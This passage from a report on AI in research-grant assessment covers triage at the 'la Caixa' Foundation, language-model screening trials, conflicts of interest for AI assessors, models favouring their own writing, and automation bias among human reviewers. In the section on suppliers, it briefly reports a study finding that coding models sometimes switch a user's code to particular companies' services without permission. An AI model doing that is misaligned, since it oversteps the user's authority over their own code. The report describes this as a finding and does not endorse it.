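A model like this would do little harm by removing the weakest tenth of applications. If it removed half, as CRANE's triage did, it would reject about a third of the winners, though CRANE's model may have been better or worse. A single human reviewer who rejected half would do almost as badly, so UKRI should test its planned triage by staff just as carefully.

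### How "la Caixa" rejects proposals

The "la Caixa" Foundation has used AI triage in its main biomedical competition since 2023. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues, who work for the Foundation and its contractors, explain how the triage works.

The team trained three biomedical language models on complete past proposals and their peer-review scores, leaving out applicants' personal details. Each model only sorts a proposal into a bottom, middle or top class, and doesn't write reviews as a chatbot would. In 2023 the bottom class covered scores below 5.54 on the Foundation's 1-to-8 scale.

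The system flags a proposal only if all three models put it in the bottom class. Two people who have served on the programme's selection committees then check it. If either has a reasonable doubt, the proposal goes to full peer review with the rest. Otherwise, the Foundation rejects it at this stage.

In 2022 the Foundation ran a shadow trial on 546 proposals. The models flagged 116, and the checkers would have restored 30 and rejected 86. One of those 86 won a grant in the real competition. Its description was very unlike those of the programme's usual winners, and its peer reviews were mixed because some reviewers thought its impact would be too local.

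Losing one winner is, on its own, only modest evidence that the triage works, because few proposals win anyway. At a success rate of 5 per cent, roughly the programme's usual rate, 86 proposals picked at random would contain about four winners, and they would contain one or none about 7 per cent of the time.

The 65 proposals that the checkers restored in 2022 and 2023 are better evidence. About ten would have reached the interview stage if they had been typical, but only one did, and none won. The checkers presumably thought these were the best of the flagged proposals, so the rest were probably weaker still.

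That reasoning fails if the models and the checkers overlook the same kind of project. The Foundation had also given the checkers 13 proposals that the models hadn't flagged, and the checkers would have rejected one that later won a grant. This suggests that the checkers do sometimes overlook a project worth funding.

| Year | Submitted | Flagged by all three models | Restored | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
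| 2022 (shadow trial) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86 |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 |

The 2025 figures for flagged and restored proposals come from a *Nature* report quoted in Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*. The "la Caixa" Foundation's *Results of the Call* (2025) confirms the 76 rejections and adds that 34 of the remaining 638 proposals won. In the latest round, the Foundation rejected 78 of 800 proposals in this way, and one more applicant withdrew after the AI flagged their proposal (*Results of the Call*, 2026).

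Inés Bouzón-Arnáiz of the Foundation told *Nature* that the triage removes proposals with "no chance of being finally selected". The shadow trial shows that this claim is slightly too strong.

The savings in review work are modest. At least three experts review each proposal, so the 76 rejections in 2025 saved at least 228 full reviews but required 244 quick checks. The average load for that year's 284 experts fell from about 7.5 reviews to 6.7. Many of the checkers in the trial doubted that this was worthwhile and suggested a lottery among the proposals that passed an initial screening. The Foundation answered that any reduction helps. It also feared that a lottery would fund weak projects, because about 30 per cent of the proposals that reached peer review were still immature.

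### What a rejected applicant loses

Carbonell Cortés and colleagues wrote in 2024 that their major concern was that applicants could not contest a rejection at this stage. A rejection also affects the following year. Under the "la Caixa" Foundation's *2027 Call* (2026), if a proposal fails this check, the researchers who led it or led a partner institution's part of it can't lead a proposal in the next year's competition. The Foundation also bars researchers whose proposals scored poorly in peer review, but at least three experts have read those proposals in full.

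Applicants can't learn much from the model either. The team's charts show how a proposal's predicted quality changes when a section is left out. In one published example, removing the section on ethical and social issues raised the predicted quality. That doesn't show the applicant what was wrong with the section, and it would be bad advice to delete it. *Innovative approaches to improve research assessment* (Carbonell Cortés and Bouzon Arnaiz, 2025) announced plans for better explanations and public access to the algorithm.

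The 2024 paper also recommends checking whether the models flag an unusual share of proposals led by women. The Foundation doesn't publish the flags by gender, but its published totals allow a rough check. Over the 2025 and 2026 rounds, 11.5 per cent of proposals led by women dropped out at this stage, compared with 9.0 per cent of those led by men. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Women's proposals also reached interviews less often in both years, so the models may have picked up a pattern in the human scores, whatever caused it. The Foundation's own study before the trial found no systematic bias in those scores.

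Mistakes may also compound. The Foundation plans to retrain the models every year and to count the proposals it rejected at triage as examples of the bottom class, although no peer reviewer scored them. If the system wrongly rejects an unusual project, that error will become part of the next year's training data.

Other funders can't simply copy the scheme. The Foundation found that it couldn't train the models for its own innovation programme, because there were too few past proposals and their structure and criteria varied too much.

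### An Indian test of a chatbot-style model

A funder without years of suitable data could use a general language model for triage. Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues tested this on 959 proposals to a national programme in India (*Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding*, 2026). A screening committee had already sent 323 of them to peer review and rejected the other 636.

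The researchers gave the language model the proposals' objectives and asked whether each one fitted the programme's themes. They compared its answers with those of a much simpler method, which looked for words from hand-made lists. The lists reflected the programme's preference for policy research over technology.

| | Language model | Keyword method |
|---|---|---|
| Committee's choices it kept | 148 (45.8%) | 255 (78.9%) |
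| Committee's choices it missed | 175 | 68 |
| Committee's rejections it kept | 96 | 115 |

The language model missed more than half of the proposals that the committee wanted, partly because it kept only 244 proposals, while the keyword method kept 370. Even if the funder had topped up the model's list to 370 with random picks from the rest, the list would have contained only about 55 per cent of the committee's choices.

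The study doesn't show that language models are bad at triage in general. The researchers don't name the model, and they combined it with fixed rules that excluded any proposal containing certain out-of-scope phrases, so the rules may have caused some of the misses. They also don't describe testing the keyword lists on new proposals. If they adjusted the lists while looking at these 959, the results would overstate how well the keyword method works.

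MIT Solve's *The future of grant making* reports the opposite. It found AI most reliable at checking basic eligibility and fit with the funder's priorities, such as whether a proposal matched a stated geographic focus. A model can look up a location in the text, but deciding whether a project is mainly about policy or technology takes judgement. "Fit with the call" covers both tasks, so a funder should test the specific question it plans to ask.

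It could also combine the two methods and reject a proposal only if both would. In the Indian data, this would have sent 464 proposals to peer review and missed at most 68 of the committee's choices, since it could miss only those that the keyword method also missed.

### Why the losses stay invisible

Nagarajappa and colleagues could count the 175 misses only because a committee had already judged every proposal. If the funder had relied on the language model instead, the model would have passed on 244 proposals, and the committee would have agreed with about 61 per cent of them. The peer reviewers would still have had plenty of relevant proposals to read, and the funder could have spent its whole budget, but its records would not have shown that the model had missed 175 others.

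An audit sample can reveal rejected proposals that the committee would have wanted. If the funder had sent a random 100 of the 715 rejected proposals back to the committee, it would have wanted about 24 of them. Even a sample of 30 would probably have contained about seven, which is enough reason to stop the triage.

Rare mistakes are much harder to find. If a sample of *n* rejections contains no mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. To show that fewer than one rejected proposal in 100 would have won, a funder would need to review about 300 rejections and find no winners among them. The "la Caixa" Foundation rejects fewer than 80 proposals a year at this stage, so it would need about four years even if it reviewed every one.

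The sampled proposals should go through the full process and be able to win grants. Reviewers shouldn't know which ones they are, because they may otherwise assume these proposals have no chance. The two human checks in the Spanish scheme are useful but can't replace such a sample, because they correct only the mistakes the checkers recognise.

### Should AI have any say on merit?

Technopolis Group, a policy consultancy, thinks public innovation funders should limit or prohibit the use of AI to score, rank or exclude proposals. It would let AI check documents and give a non-binding opinion as a second reader.

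Technopolis Group mainly argues that a proposal's merit depends on the funder's own policy aims, such as helping poorer regions or supporting projects that wouldn't happen without the money, so a model can't detect it from the proposal alone. Someone has to weigh those aims against one another and answer for the result. Technopolis Group also argues that AI agrees with people about clearly strong and clearly weak proposals but struggles with those in the middle, where competitive funders make most of their hard choices.

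Much of this criticism also applies to human reviewers, who disagree about mid-ranked applications and like polished writing too. A rule that only people may judge merit does not improve their judgements. But the point about responsibility holds even if the model is as accurate as a reviewer. An applicant can ask a panel chair why regional benefit counted for less than novelty, and the chair has the authority to change that weighting next year.

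Such a rule is also hard to enforce, because an eligibility check can include judgements of merit. The "la Caixa" Foundation calls its triage a check of "content eligibility", but the models learned from merit scores.

Others hope that AI will make funding fairer. *Breaking the gatekeepers* (2025) argues that AI could disrupt a system that favours senior investigators and sidelines younger scientists and new ideas. That might happen if the funder chose the criteria from scratch, but a model that learned from past scores would be more likely to preserve the old preferences.

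### One vote, or a second opinion

Instead of banning AI or using it for triage, a funder could give the model one vote among several, as Thelwall and colleagues suggest and KMi is testing. In the calculation above, replacing one of three reviewers with the AI lowers the panel's correlation with another reviewer's score only from 0.34 to 0.33. With 300 applications, this would free 300 human reviews that the funder could use for applications near the funding line. The human reviewers can also outvote the model, which they can't do at triage.

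But the AI's vote still affects some outcomes, and the funder can't show applicants that every AI vote was reasonable. The funder could instead use the AI as a second opinion with no fixed weight. The assessment might then lead the panel to reconsider a proposal, but the panel would need its own reasons to change the score.

Stanford Impact Labs, which funds research on social problems, tried something close to this. It receives more than 70 letters of interest a year, and generalist reviewers cut them to about 15 before subject experts get involved. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a system in which several AI agents wrote background reports on each letter, including a literature review. Another agent then compared the letters in pairs more than a thousand times. The team used the results to rank the letters with Elo ratings, a system used for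 chess players that raises the winner's rating more when it beats a stronger opponent.

The team tested the system on more than 200 past applications and reports that the AI did as well as the generalist reviewers at spotting the projects that Stanford Impact Labs eventually funded. The AI's result is more impressive because the test favoured the reviewers, whose support an application normally needed to be funded.

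The claim also calls for caution because the organisation published no correlation or error range with it. The organisation funds few projects, so a sizeable difference could look like a tie. It doesn't say whether the agents could find news about past winners while researching the old applications, which would have revealed some of the answers.

In the 2025–26 round, staff made their usual assessments first, then saw the AI reports before settling the shortlist, which let them see what the reports added. They say the reports raised points about borderline proposals that the human reviewers had missed, and later helped them choose subject experts and interview questions. They also found that the AI might change which fields or methods reach the shortlist, but couldn't yet tell whether that would be a bias or an improvement.

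The AI ranking took two days and cost about $200, while the usual process cost about $3,000. But Stanford Impact Labs says people will continue to review every proposal. As long as they do, the AI ranking provides extra information, and its $200 is added to the cost of the usual process.

### Where AI might decide alone

The case for letting AI decide is strongest when grants are small. Suppose a charity gives £1,000 travel grants and pays £50 for each review. If the better of two trips is worth 10 per cent more than the other, choosing correctly gains £100, but two reviews cost the same amount. An AI ranking or a lottery would be cheaper. The stakes for each applicant are also low, and rejected applicants can usually apply again within months.

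Urgent grants are a harder case. In an outbreak, waiting a month for peer review could do more harm than making a few bad awards, but a model also has the fewest relevant examples when the disease is new. A funder could reduce the risk by paying a small first instalment on the AI's advice and having experts decide on the rest. The funder could then stop funding a poor project, but a good project that the AI rejected would still lose a month.

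In Deep Funding, a scheme for funding open-source software, several models each propose how to split the money among projects. A human jury judges only a sample of comparisons, and the scheme follows the proposal that best matches the jury's judgments.

This makes good use of scarce human attention if the models differ a lot. If one model agreed with the jury on 75 per cent of comparisons and another on 60 per cent, about 75 comparisons would be enough for the gap to exceed the usual margin of error. For models that agreed 61 and 57 per cent of the time, close to the accuracy of the best UK model, it would take more than 1,000. (These figures assume that the models' mistakes are independent.)

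A random sample may also contain too few unusual projects to reveal a bias against them. If small-language proposals made up a tenth of a grant competition, only about one comparison in 100 would involve two of them. A research funder that tried this approach would need to sample such proposals more heavily and decide what to do when the jurors disagree, as grant reviewers often do.

### Accuracy, cost of error and the chance to put it right

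These cases differ mainly in what happens when the AI is wrong. For triage, a funder can write the choice as a simple rule. It should reject an application without a full review only if:

*p* × *L* × (1 − *a*) < *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the application would have won, *L* is the loss from rejecting an application that would have won, *a* is the chance that an appeal or another check corrects the mistake, and *c* is the money that early rejection saves.

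In the Spanish programme, for example, Carbonell Cortés and colleagues estimate that selection costs about 3 per cent of the programme's funding, which comes to roughly €1,500 per proposal in 2023. Early rejection saves less than that, because the figure includes interviews and the checkers must also be paid. When a better project is wrongly rejected, its grant goes to another project, so the loss is the difference in value between the two. If the rejected project would have been worth 10 per cent more than its replacement, the loss on a grant of about €800,000 would be about €80,000.

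If applicants can't appeal, the funder should reject a proposal early only if its chance of winning is below 1,500/80,000, or about 1.9 per cent. In the shadow trial, one of the 116 flagged proposals won, which is 0.9 per cent. But with so few cases, the true rate could be nearly 5 per cent, so the trial doesn't prove that the triage is worth its cost, though it may well be.

The limit is sensitive to the assumptions. If the lost project were worth 50 per cent more than its replacement, the limit would fall to about 0.4 per cent. This matters for unusual ideas, which may be less likely to win but more valuable when they succeed. If appeals corrected half the mistakes, the limit would double, before counting the cost of hearing them. Barring an applicant from the next round increases the loss, so a funder that drops this penalty can justify more triage with the same model.

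The rule counts only the funder's gains and losses. A rejected applicant may have spent weeks on the proposal and received no expert comments. Giving such applicants a short explanation written by a person and the right to apply again would take little work compared with a full review.

The same reasoning supports giving AI much more weight at the eligibility check, where an applicant can point to a missing form and have the mistake corrected in a day. When reviewers score proposals, the funder can give the AI only as much weight as its tested accuracy supports. The regression figures apply only to that model and those UK calls, so another funder would have to calculate its own, and give the model no weight on any type of proposal where it does no better than chance.

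Cancelling existing grants calls for the most caution. A cancelled project may lose staff and samples that a successful appeal six months later can't bring back. The grant also passed expert review when the funder awarded it, and that review is probably better evidence than a model's label. A flag from a model could justify asking the researcher a question, but a person should find independent grounds before cancelling the grant.

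## Whose interests can shape an AI assessment?

A funder would not let a reviewer score a close friend's application, even if that reviewer's scores were usually the most accurate on the panel. Misjudging one friend's application would hardly affect the reviewer's average accuracy over a hundred others. Funders therefore have separate rules on conflicts of interest, which they wrote for human reviewers.

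### How the rules work for human reviewers

A reviewer can have a conflict of interest without being biased. Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, a Swedish research foundation, asks in *Conflicts of interest* whether anything "erodes confidence in a member's impartiality". Its list of conflicts includes applications from which the reviewer could gain or lose, and applications by relatives, close friends and close colleagues.

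At NIH, reviewers must disclose possible conflicts before they take part, and an official decides what to do about each one. Some conflicts keep a reviewer off the committee. With others, the reviewer can serve but must leave the room when the committee discusses that application. Reviewers who haven't completed NIH's *Pre-Meeting Conflict of Interest Certification* can't submit critiques or scores. After the meeting, reviewers sign again to confirm that they were absent when the committee discussed applications on which they had a conflict.

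An older NIH sheet, *COI Information*, also makes outside reviewers "personally responsible" for identifying and certifying their conflicts. NIH requires them to sign under penalty of perjury and forbids them to use an application's contents for their own benefit.

The system relies heavily on reviewers' honesty, because a funder can look up a reviewer's employer but has no way to look up a personal grudge. It is also hard to run in a small field where everyone knows everyone. The Swiss National Science Foundation's *Conflicts of Interest (COI)* acknowledges this difficulty but points out that Swiss applicants have a constitutional right to an impartial procedure.

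### Moora's objection

According to ERR News, Mari Moora of the University of Tartu said in November 2026 that human experts are personally responsible for their assessments, declare that they have no conflict of interest and risk their reputations if they act improperly. She argued that an AI assessor offers none of these safeguards, and that it is hard to tell what considerations lie behind its assessments.

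Kristiina Tõnnisson replied for the Estonian Research Council that its trial used only past projects, in closed environments. She said the council wanted to learn which criteria AI struggled with before considering it for real competitions.

This is a reasonable defence of the trial, since no one can lose a grant because of it. But the reported reply doesn't address conflicts of interest or responsibility. A closed environment can keep an application confidential, but it doesn't show who chose the platform or what its supplier stands to gain. The Estonian Research Council's *Guidelines for the Expert Panel* (2024) have a section on avoiding conflicts of interest among human experts, so the council will need an equivalent for AI if it goes beyond the trial.

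### The supplier

The company that supplies the model may apply for the money itself or partner with an applicant. It may also compete with an applicant, for example one who wants to build a free alternative to its chatbot. These interests can affect the scores even if nobody at the company tampers with them, because training can leave a model biased toward its maker's products.

In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models to recommend brands. Anthropic's models named Claude, the company's own AI assistant, in 92 per cent of their answers about assistants, while other companies' models named it in 15 per cent of theirs. This bias did not extend to other products, and Google's models recommended Google's search engine and browser less often than other companies' models did. *The Invisible Hand* (2025) reports that models that write code also favour particular companies'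 services, and can switch a user's code to those services without permission.

These results give a funder a reason to test its model on proposals that mention the model's supplier or a rival. They don't show that the scores would be biased, because naming a brand is a very different task from scoring a research plan.

A model can also pick up another company's preferences. Developers often have one model judge which of two answers is better, then train a second model on the verdicts. Parikh studied this in Tulu 3, an open model trained on verdicts from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Where the two models originally favoured different brands, the training moved Tulu's choices about 8 percentage points towards GPT-4o's. The estimate is rough (the range is 2 to 14 points), and Parikh had to use a later version of GPT-4o than the one that gave the verdicts. The training data contained almost no comparisons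 of these brands, so a funder couldn't have found the preference by searching the data.

Suppliers also benefit when their tool appears to perform well. Staff and contractors of the "la Caixa" Foundation produced the main study of its triage system. They did report the winner that the system would have rejected, but a funder should still have someone without a stake in the tool repeat such a test.

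### The official who writes the prompt

An official who wants a particular result can steer the scores by changing the instructions. Take proposals F and G, where the model scored F 0.05 points higher. Suppose the official prefers G, and each new wording has an independent 40 per cent chance of putting G first. If the official tries five wordings, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one will put G first (1 − 0.6⁵). The official can then keep that wording, delete the others and truthfully report that the AI ranked G first.

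This doesn't require much dishonesty. An official who is sure that G is better will see a prompt that favours F as a bad prompt and try to improve it. Officials are more tempted to do this when they have a political aim, as they may when they use a model to pick humanities grants to cancel. A funder can prevent most of this by finalizing the prompt before anyone opens the applications.

### Past winners

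Training an AI tool on past awards helps applicants who resemble past winners, even if nobody intends it. *Kadri Raudvere ja Marko Piirsoo* describes a workshop at the Estonian Research Council where experienced research managers imagined how AI might change grants by 2040. They warned that AI decision systems could amplify existing biases and favour mediocre science. Past winners may also advise the funder on which tool to buy, and a tool that gives high scores to the kind of work they like will seem good to them.

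Well-known names may also bring an advantage. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) found that AI search ranked the same web page lower when it carried an invented brand name instead of its real one. Rewriting the page to suit AI search did not close the gap. If grant models behave the same way, a team at an obscure institute couldn't overcome this disadvantage by writing a better proposal. Removing names would help, though a model might still recognise a famous group from its methods. It would also prevent the model from assessing the team's record.

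### Does a model favour its own writing?

An applicant may write a proposal with the same model that the funder uses to score it. An early study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), found that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each favoured their own summaries when comparing summaries of news articles. GPT-4 could tell its own text from that of people and the other two models with 73.5 per cent accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own text better, the models' preference for it also grew.

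Later work found a simpler explanation for part of this apparent favouritism. A model that can't tell a good answer from a bad one will sometimes choose a bad answer, whether it is its own or another model's. To account for this, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) replaced the judge's inferior answers with equally inferior ones from other models. In one test, a small Llama model gave its own inferior answers a 39 per cent chance of winning and the replacements about 32 per cent. Only about half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant after this correction.

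Clear criteria don't eliminate models' bias towards their own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used criteria that software can check, such as whether a text contains commas. Some models were over 50 per cent more likely to pass their own failed answers than those of unrelated models. On coding tests, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to do so, although 97 per cent of its verdicts were right. On medical conversations, where the criteria are more subjective, the bias moved models' scores by up to 10 points. Some models judged their own answers more harshly than others'. Using a committee of models from five families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

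AI assessors can also favour text written by related models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that four families of open-weight models favoured text from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

A preference for AI-written text may matter more than either. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between human and AI descriptions of the same item. Every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones at least 77 per cent of the time, while people chose them 36 per cent of the time. Models favoured their own text only about 2 percentage points more than the other models did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For research abstracts, they favoured their own text slightly less than the other models did. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and the experiment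 could have missed an effect of 3 points or less.

The closest evidence on selecting people comes from hiring. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several models write their own versions of 2,245 human-written CVs. In simulated hiring, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written CVs, so a 20 per cent chance would rise to about 25 to 32 per cent. Results were mixed when models compared their own CVs with other models' CVs. Telling the model to ignore a CV's origin, or adding votes from smaller models, reduced the preference for its own CVs over human-written ones by 17 to 63 per cent.

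Studies of peer review disagree about whether AI reviewers favour AI-written papers. In the simulation in *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers accepted 78 per cent of AI-written papers and 49 per cent of human-written ones. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* examined more than 125,000 pairings of real papers and reviews from machine-learning conferences. Reviewers who had used AI at first seemed especially lenient towards papers whose authors had used it, by about 0.4 points, but this difference disappeared when the researchers allowed for the papers' quality. Reviewers who used AI were more lenient towards all weak papers, and weak papers were more often AI-assisted. People were also involved in those reviews, so the results don't show what a model would do alone.

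Bias toward a particular model seems to exist in some cases but is usually small, while applicants who write without AI may face a larger disadvantage. Raudvere and Piirsoo report that about a third of researchers used language models in Estonia's 2024 grant round, mostly for editing, translation and finding literature. If all the models prefer AI-written prose, a funder wouldn't help the other two-thirds much by switching suppliers.

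### Is a model neutral because it has no friends?

One advantage of a model is that it has no career to advance and no former students or rivals among the applicants. In a country as small as Estonia, every specialist on a topic may know the applicant, and a model could give a second opinion when they all have to withdraw.

A funder can check a model for favouritism by changing the university named in an application and running the assessment again, whereas a human reviewer who secretly dislikes that university will probably never admit it.

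The people who choose the model, write the prompt and decide which results the panel sees have careers and friends, and their conflicts of interest can affect more applications than a reviewer's would. A reviewer with a friend in the competition can leave the room while the panel discusses that friend's application, but the person who writes the prompt influences every score.

People have to declare the model's conflicts, because asking the model to declare its own wouldn't solve the problem. In the study by Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-4 rarely identified a text as its own when shown only that text, even if it had written it. The model would also face no penalty for a false answer.

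### A declaration for AI assessments

Published research already contains short disclosures of such interests. Żatuchin discloses that he runs a company that measures how AI describes brands, explains why the results bear on its business, and notes that readers can recompute them from public data. Parikh discloses that Claude helped with the analysis and writing of a study whose subjects included several Claude models.

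A funder's declaration could cover the following points.

| What to declare | Who declares it | What happens if there is a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the supplier, or the maker of the underlying model, is an applicant, partner or direct competitor in the call | Supplier | The funder uses another supplier's model, or only people, for the whole call |
| Who chose the model and who wrote the prompt, with their ties to applicants and the supplier | Each official, by name | A colleague without those ties takes over |
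| Who paid for the tool and its testing, including discounts and free use | Funder | Someone independent repeats the test |
| Jobs, grants, shares or free computing from the supplier in the past three years | Applicants | The model does not score their applications |
| Who has withdrawn, and from what | The officer in charge of conflicts | The officer checks that they stayed out |

An ordinary chatbot subscription shouldn't count as a link, or nearly every applicant would have a conflict of interest. The funder should also keep the declarations out of the text that the model reads. Panickssery and colleagues found that on one set of summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference when the researchers swapped the authorship labels.

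Officials should sign both before and after the assessment, as people do at NIH. Beforehand, they should declare their ties and confirm the final prompt. Afterwards, they should confirm that they ran no other prompts and that the model scored none of the excluded applications. The official who gives the scores to the panel should sign for them, which would provide some of the personal responsibility that Moora found missing.

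### A grantee of the company that made the model

Suppose an AI company gave Dr Lind, a university researcher, £80,000 last year. She now applies to a public funder for a grant to study how pupils learn with the company's AI tutor. Hers is one of 60 applications. Two human reviewers and the company's model score each application, and the funder gives the three scores equal weight.

If the third assessor were an employee of the company, the funder would probably exclude them. The *reviewer conflict of interest policies* of FFAR, a US foundation for agricultural research, bar reviewers from evaluating applications from their employer. That rule alone might not cover this case, because Lind's application comes from her university. Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's broader test would cover it, because the employee's company could benefit from the grant. The company has the same stake when its model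 is the assessor, even though the model has no stake of its own.

The funder could test for bias by replacing the company's name in Lind's proposal with that of an equally famous rival. An invented name would work less well, because the model might score the proposal lower for naming an unfamiliar company. If single scores vary by about 0.9 points, as in Thorne and colleagues' experiment, the funder would need about 140 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 points at the 5 per cent significance level. The conflict of interest would remain even if the test found no bias, just as a reviewer with a conflict must leave the room despite promising to be fair.

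So a third person, rather than the model, should review Lind's application. But in the UK engineering call, the best model's scores averaged 0.33 points higher than the reviewers'. If the same gap applied here, replacing the model with a person would lower Lind's average by about 0.11 points. The funder should put all the scores on the same scale before comparing them.

The model would still score Lind's 59 competitors, and a low score for any of them would help her. Human panels have the same weakness when a reviewer leaves the room for a friend's application but scores the friend's rivals. A funder could reasonably accept this risk when only one of 60 applicants is a grantee and the model has one vote in three. If the company itself applied, or if the model could reject applications before anyone read them, the funder should use a different company's model for the whole call.

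## When do reviewers depart from AI advice, and how should departures be recorded?

Funders that use AI usually promise that people will make the final decision, as CRANE did. This promise means little unless people decide against the AI when it is wrong. A departure, or override, is a human decision that differs from the AI's advice.

People often follow advice that they are free to ignore. In a 1992 flight-simulation experiment, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of the pilots complied, although their instruments contradicted the advice. Only a quarter made the same mistake with a traditional checklist. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, use the experiment to illustrate automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when one's own evidence should have led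 to a different decision. The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) says human oversight often rests on flawed assumptions, including the belief that automation does not influence human judgement.

### Screening with and without AI advice

MIT Solve, which runs funding competitions for social ventures, rejects about half of its applications in a first screening by staff. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, used its 2024 health equity competition to measure how much AI advice changes these decisions. They picked 48 of the 531 applications at random and recruited 228 screeners, of whom 72 were MIT Solve staff, judges and affiliates, and the other 156 were mostly students.

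The screeners passed or rejected each application on five criteria. MIT Solve treats three as factual, such as whether the project has reached the prototype stage. The other two require judgement about whether the application is complete and intelligible, and whether it is good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time.

OpenAI's GPT-4 assessed the same 48 applications and recommended passing 20. The researchers had it recommend a pass only if it gave at least 75 per cent confidence on every criterion. They chose this threshold, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary, because MIT Solve wanted to screen out more than half of the applications.

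The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of three conditions. In one, screeners saw no recommendation. In another, they saw the AI's verdict on each criterion, and in the third they also saw its written reasons. All screeners could read the full application. Even those without recommendations could open an AI-written summary, so they were not entirely free of AI influence.

| AI's verdict | Screeners who agreed without seeing it | Agreed after seeing the verdict | Agreed after seeing the verdict and reasons |
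|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on a factual criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject on a matter of judgement | 24% | 44% | 56% |

Agreement with the AI rose from 54 per cent without advice to 73 per cent when screeners saw only its verdicts and 75 per cent when they also saw its reasons. The screeners also became stricter, rejecting 32 per cent of applications without advice, 38 per cent with verdicts alone and 43 per cent with reasons. Experts' rejection rates shifted about as much as students'.

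Optional advice can decide an outcome. Suppose three screeners vote independently on an application that the AI would reject on a matter of judgement, and each has the average chance of rejecting it. Without advice, a majority would reject it about 14 per cent of the time. If they see the AI's reasons, a majority would reject it about 58 per cent of the time. The advice turns a likely pass into a likely rejection, even though all three screeners are free to disagree with it. The person who set the 75 per cent bar therefore has a large influence on the result without voting.

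Participants in the experiment probably relied on the AI more than a grant panel would. A timer gave them two and a half minutes per application, and the AI wrote around 200 words on each of the five criteria. Reading all five explanations at an ordinary pace would take about four minutes, longer than the time allowed for the whole application. However, panellists with forty long files to review are also short of time.

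### Did the advice improve the choices?

More agreement with the AI is welcome when the AI is right. In the 2025 paper, outside judges gave higher ratings to applications chosen by screeners who saw only the AI's verdicts than to those chosen by screeners who also saw its reasons or who had no AI help. A later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports instead that both groups with AI did better than the unaided screeners. In both versions, adding written reasons made screeners follow the AI's advice more often but did not improve their choices over verdicts alone.

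*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes the newest version of the research, in which the AI's reasons led screeners to reject substantially more applications that an independent expert panel would have advanced. Screeners seemed to read the AI's argument instead of checking the application, and so made fewer of the departures that would have corrected the AI.

*Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) concludes that the cleanest choice in screening is to withhold the AI's reasons altogether. It also suggests having the AI write the strongest case for each idea before people score it, to offset their tendency to dwell on what could go wrong.

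Withholding an AI tool's reasons can hide its faults from reviewers. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had participants act as lenders who used an AI's predictions of default. Participants overrode the AI more often when an explanation revealed that it had penalised women or non-White borrowers. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations.

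The two findings are compatible because Chan's explanations showed what drove the prediction, whereas GPT-4 wrote a plausible argument that may have had little to do with how it reached its verdict. On factual criteria, the written reasons made no significant difference to how often reviewers followed the AI's advice. A funder could therefore show reviewers the AI's factual findings immediately, such as the lack of a prototype, because they can check these in the text, and withhold its opinions on quality until they have scored the application themselves.

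A Spanish project tests reliance on AI in a setting closer to public grants. Innovation Growth Lab's *Neotec Shadow Experiment* describes its work with CDTI, Spain's national innovation agency, on a programme for young technology companies. The researchers built an AI system that writes structured assessments of an application's social impact. In a trial that does not affect the awards, they compare the predictions of different groups of evaluators with the AI-supported assessments and study how evaluators respond to the system's recommendations.

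The Innovation Growth Lab's description gives no results. The design has the advantage of using real applications, but evaluators may check the AI less carefully, or follow it less readily, when no company's funding depends on their judgments. The agency would need to measure reliance again if it used the tool in a real round.

### Child-protection staff and mistaken risk scores

People don't always follow a machine's advice. In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child-protection hotline staff a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children involved. Staff then decide whether to investigate, but the tool labels some high-risk calls "mandatory", and staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate those.

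A software fault gave the tool some wrong inputs, often zeros, which made some of its scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the scores staff saw. The fault provided a rare natural experiment, because planting such errors would have been unethical.

The staff used the tool. They investigated 71 per cent of calls whose recalculated scores warranted the mandatory label, up from 58 per cent before the tool arrived, while the share of all calls they investigated stayed at about 45 per cent. But they also noticed many of its mistakes. Among calls displayed with scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose scores the fault had lowered and around 30 per cent of the rest. Their extra suspicion seems to have been justified, since more than half of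 the investigated calls with wrongly lowered scores led the agency to offer services, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated calls.

Hotline staff were less good at resisting false alarms. They investigated 66 per cent of all calls that carried the mandatory label and 57 per cent of those given it by mistake, so they departed from 43 per cent of the mistaken labels. That is close to the 44 per cent of MIT Solve screeners who departed from the AI's judgement-based rejections after reading its reasons. The hotline result is more encouraging because staff departed more often when the label was wrong, a difference that a departure rate alone would not show.

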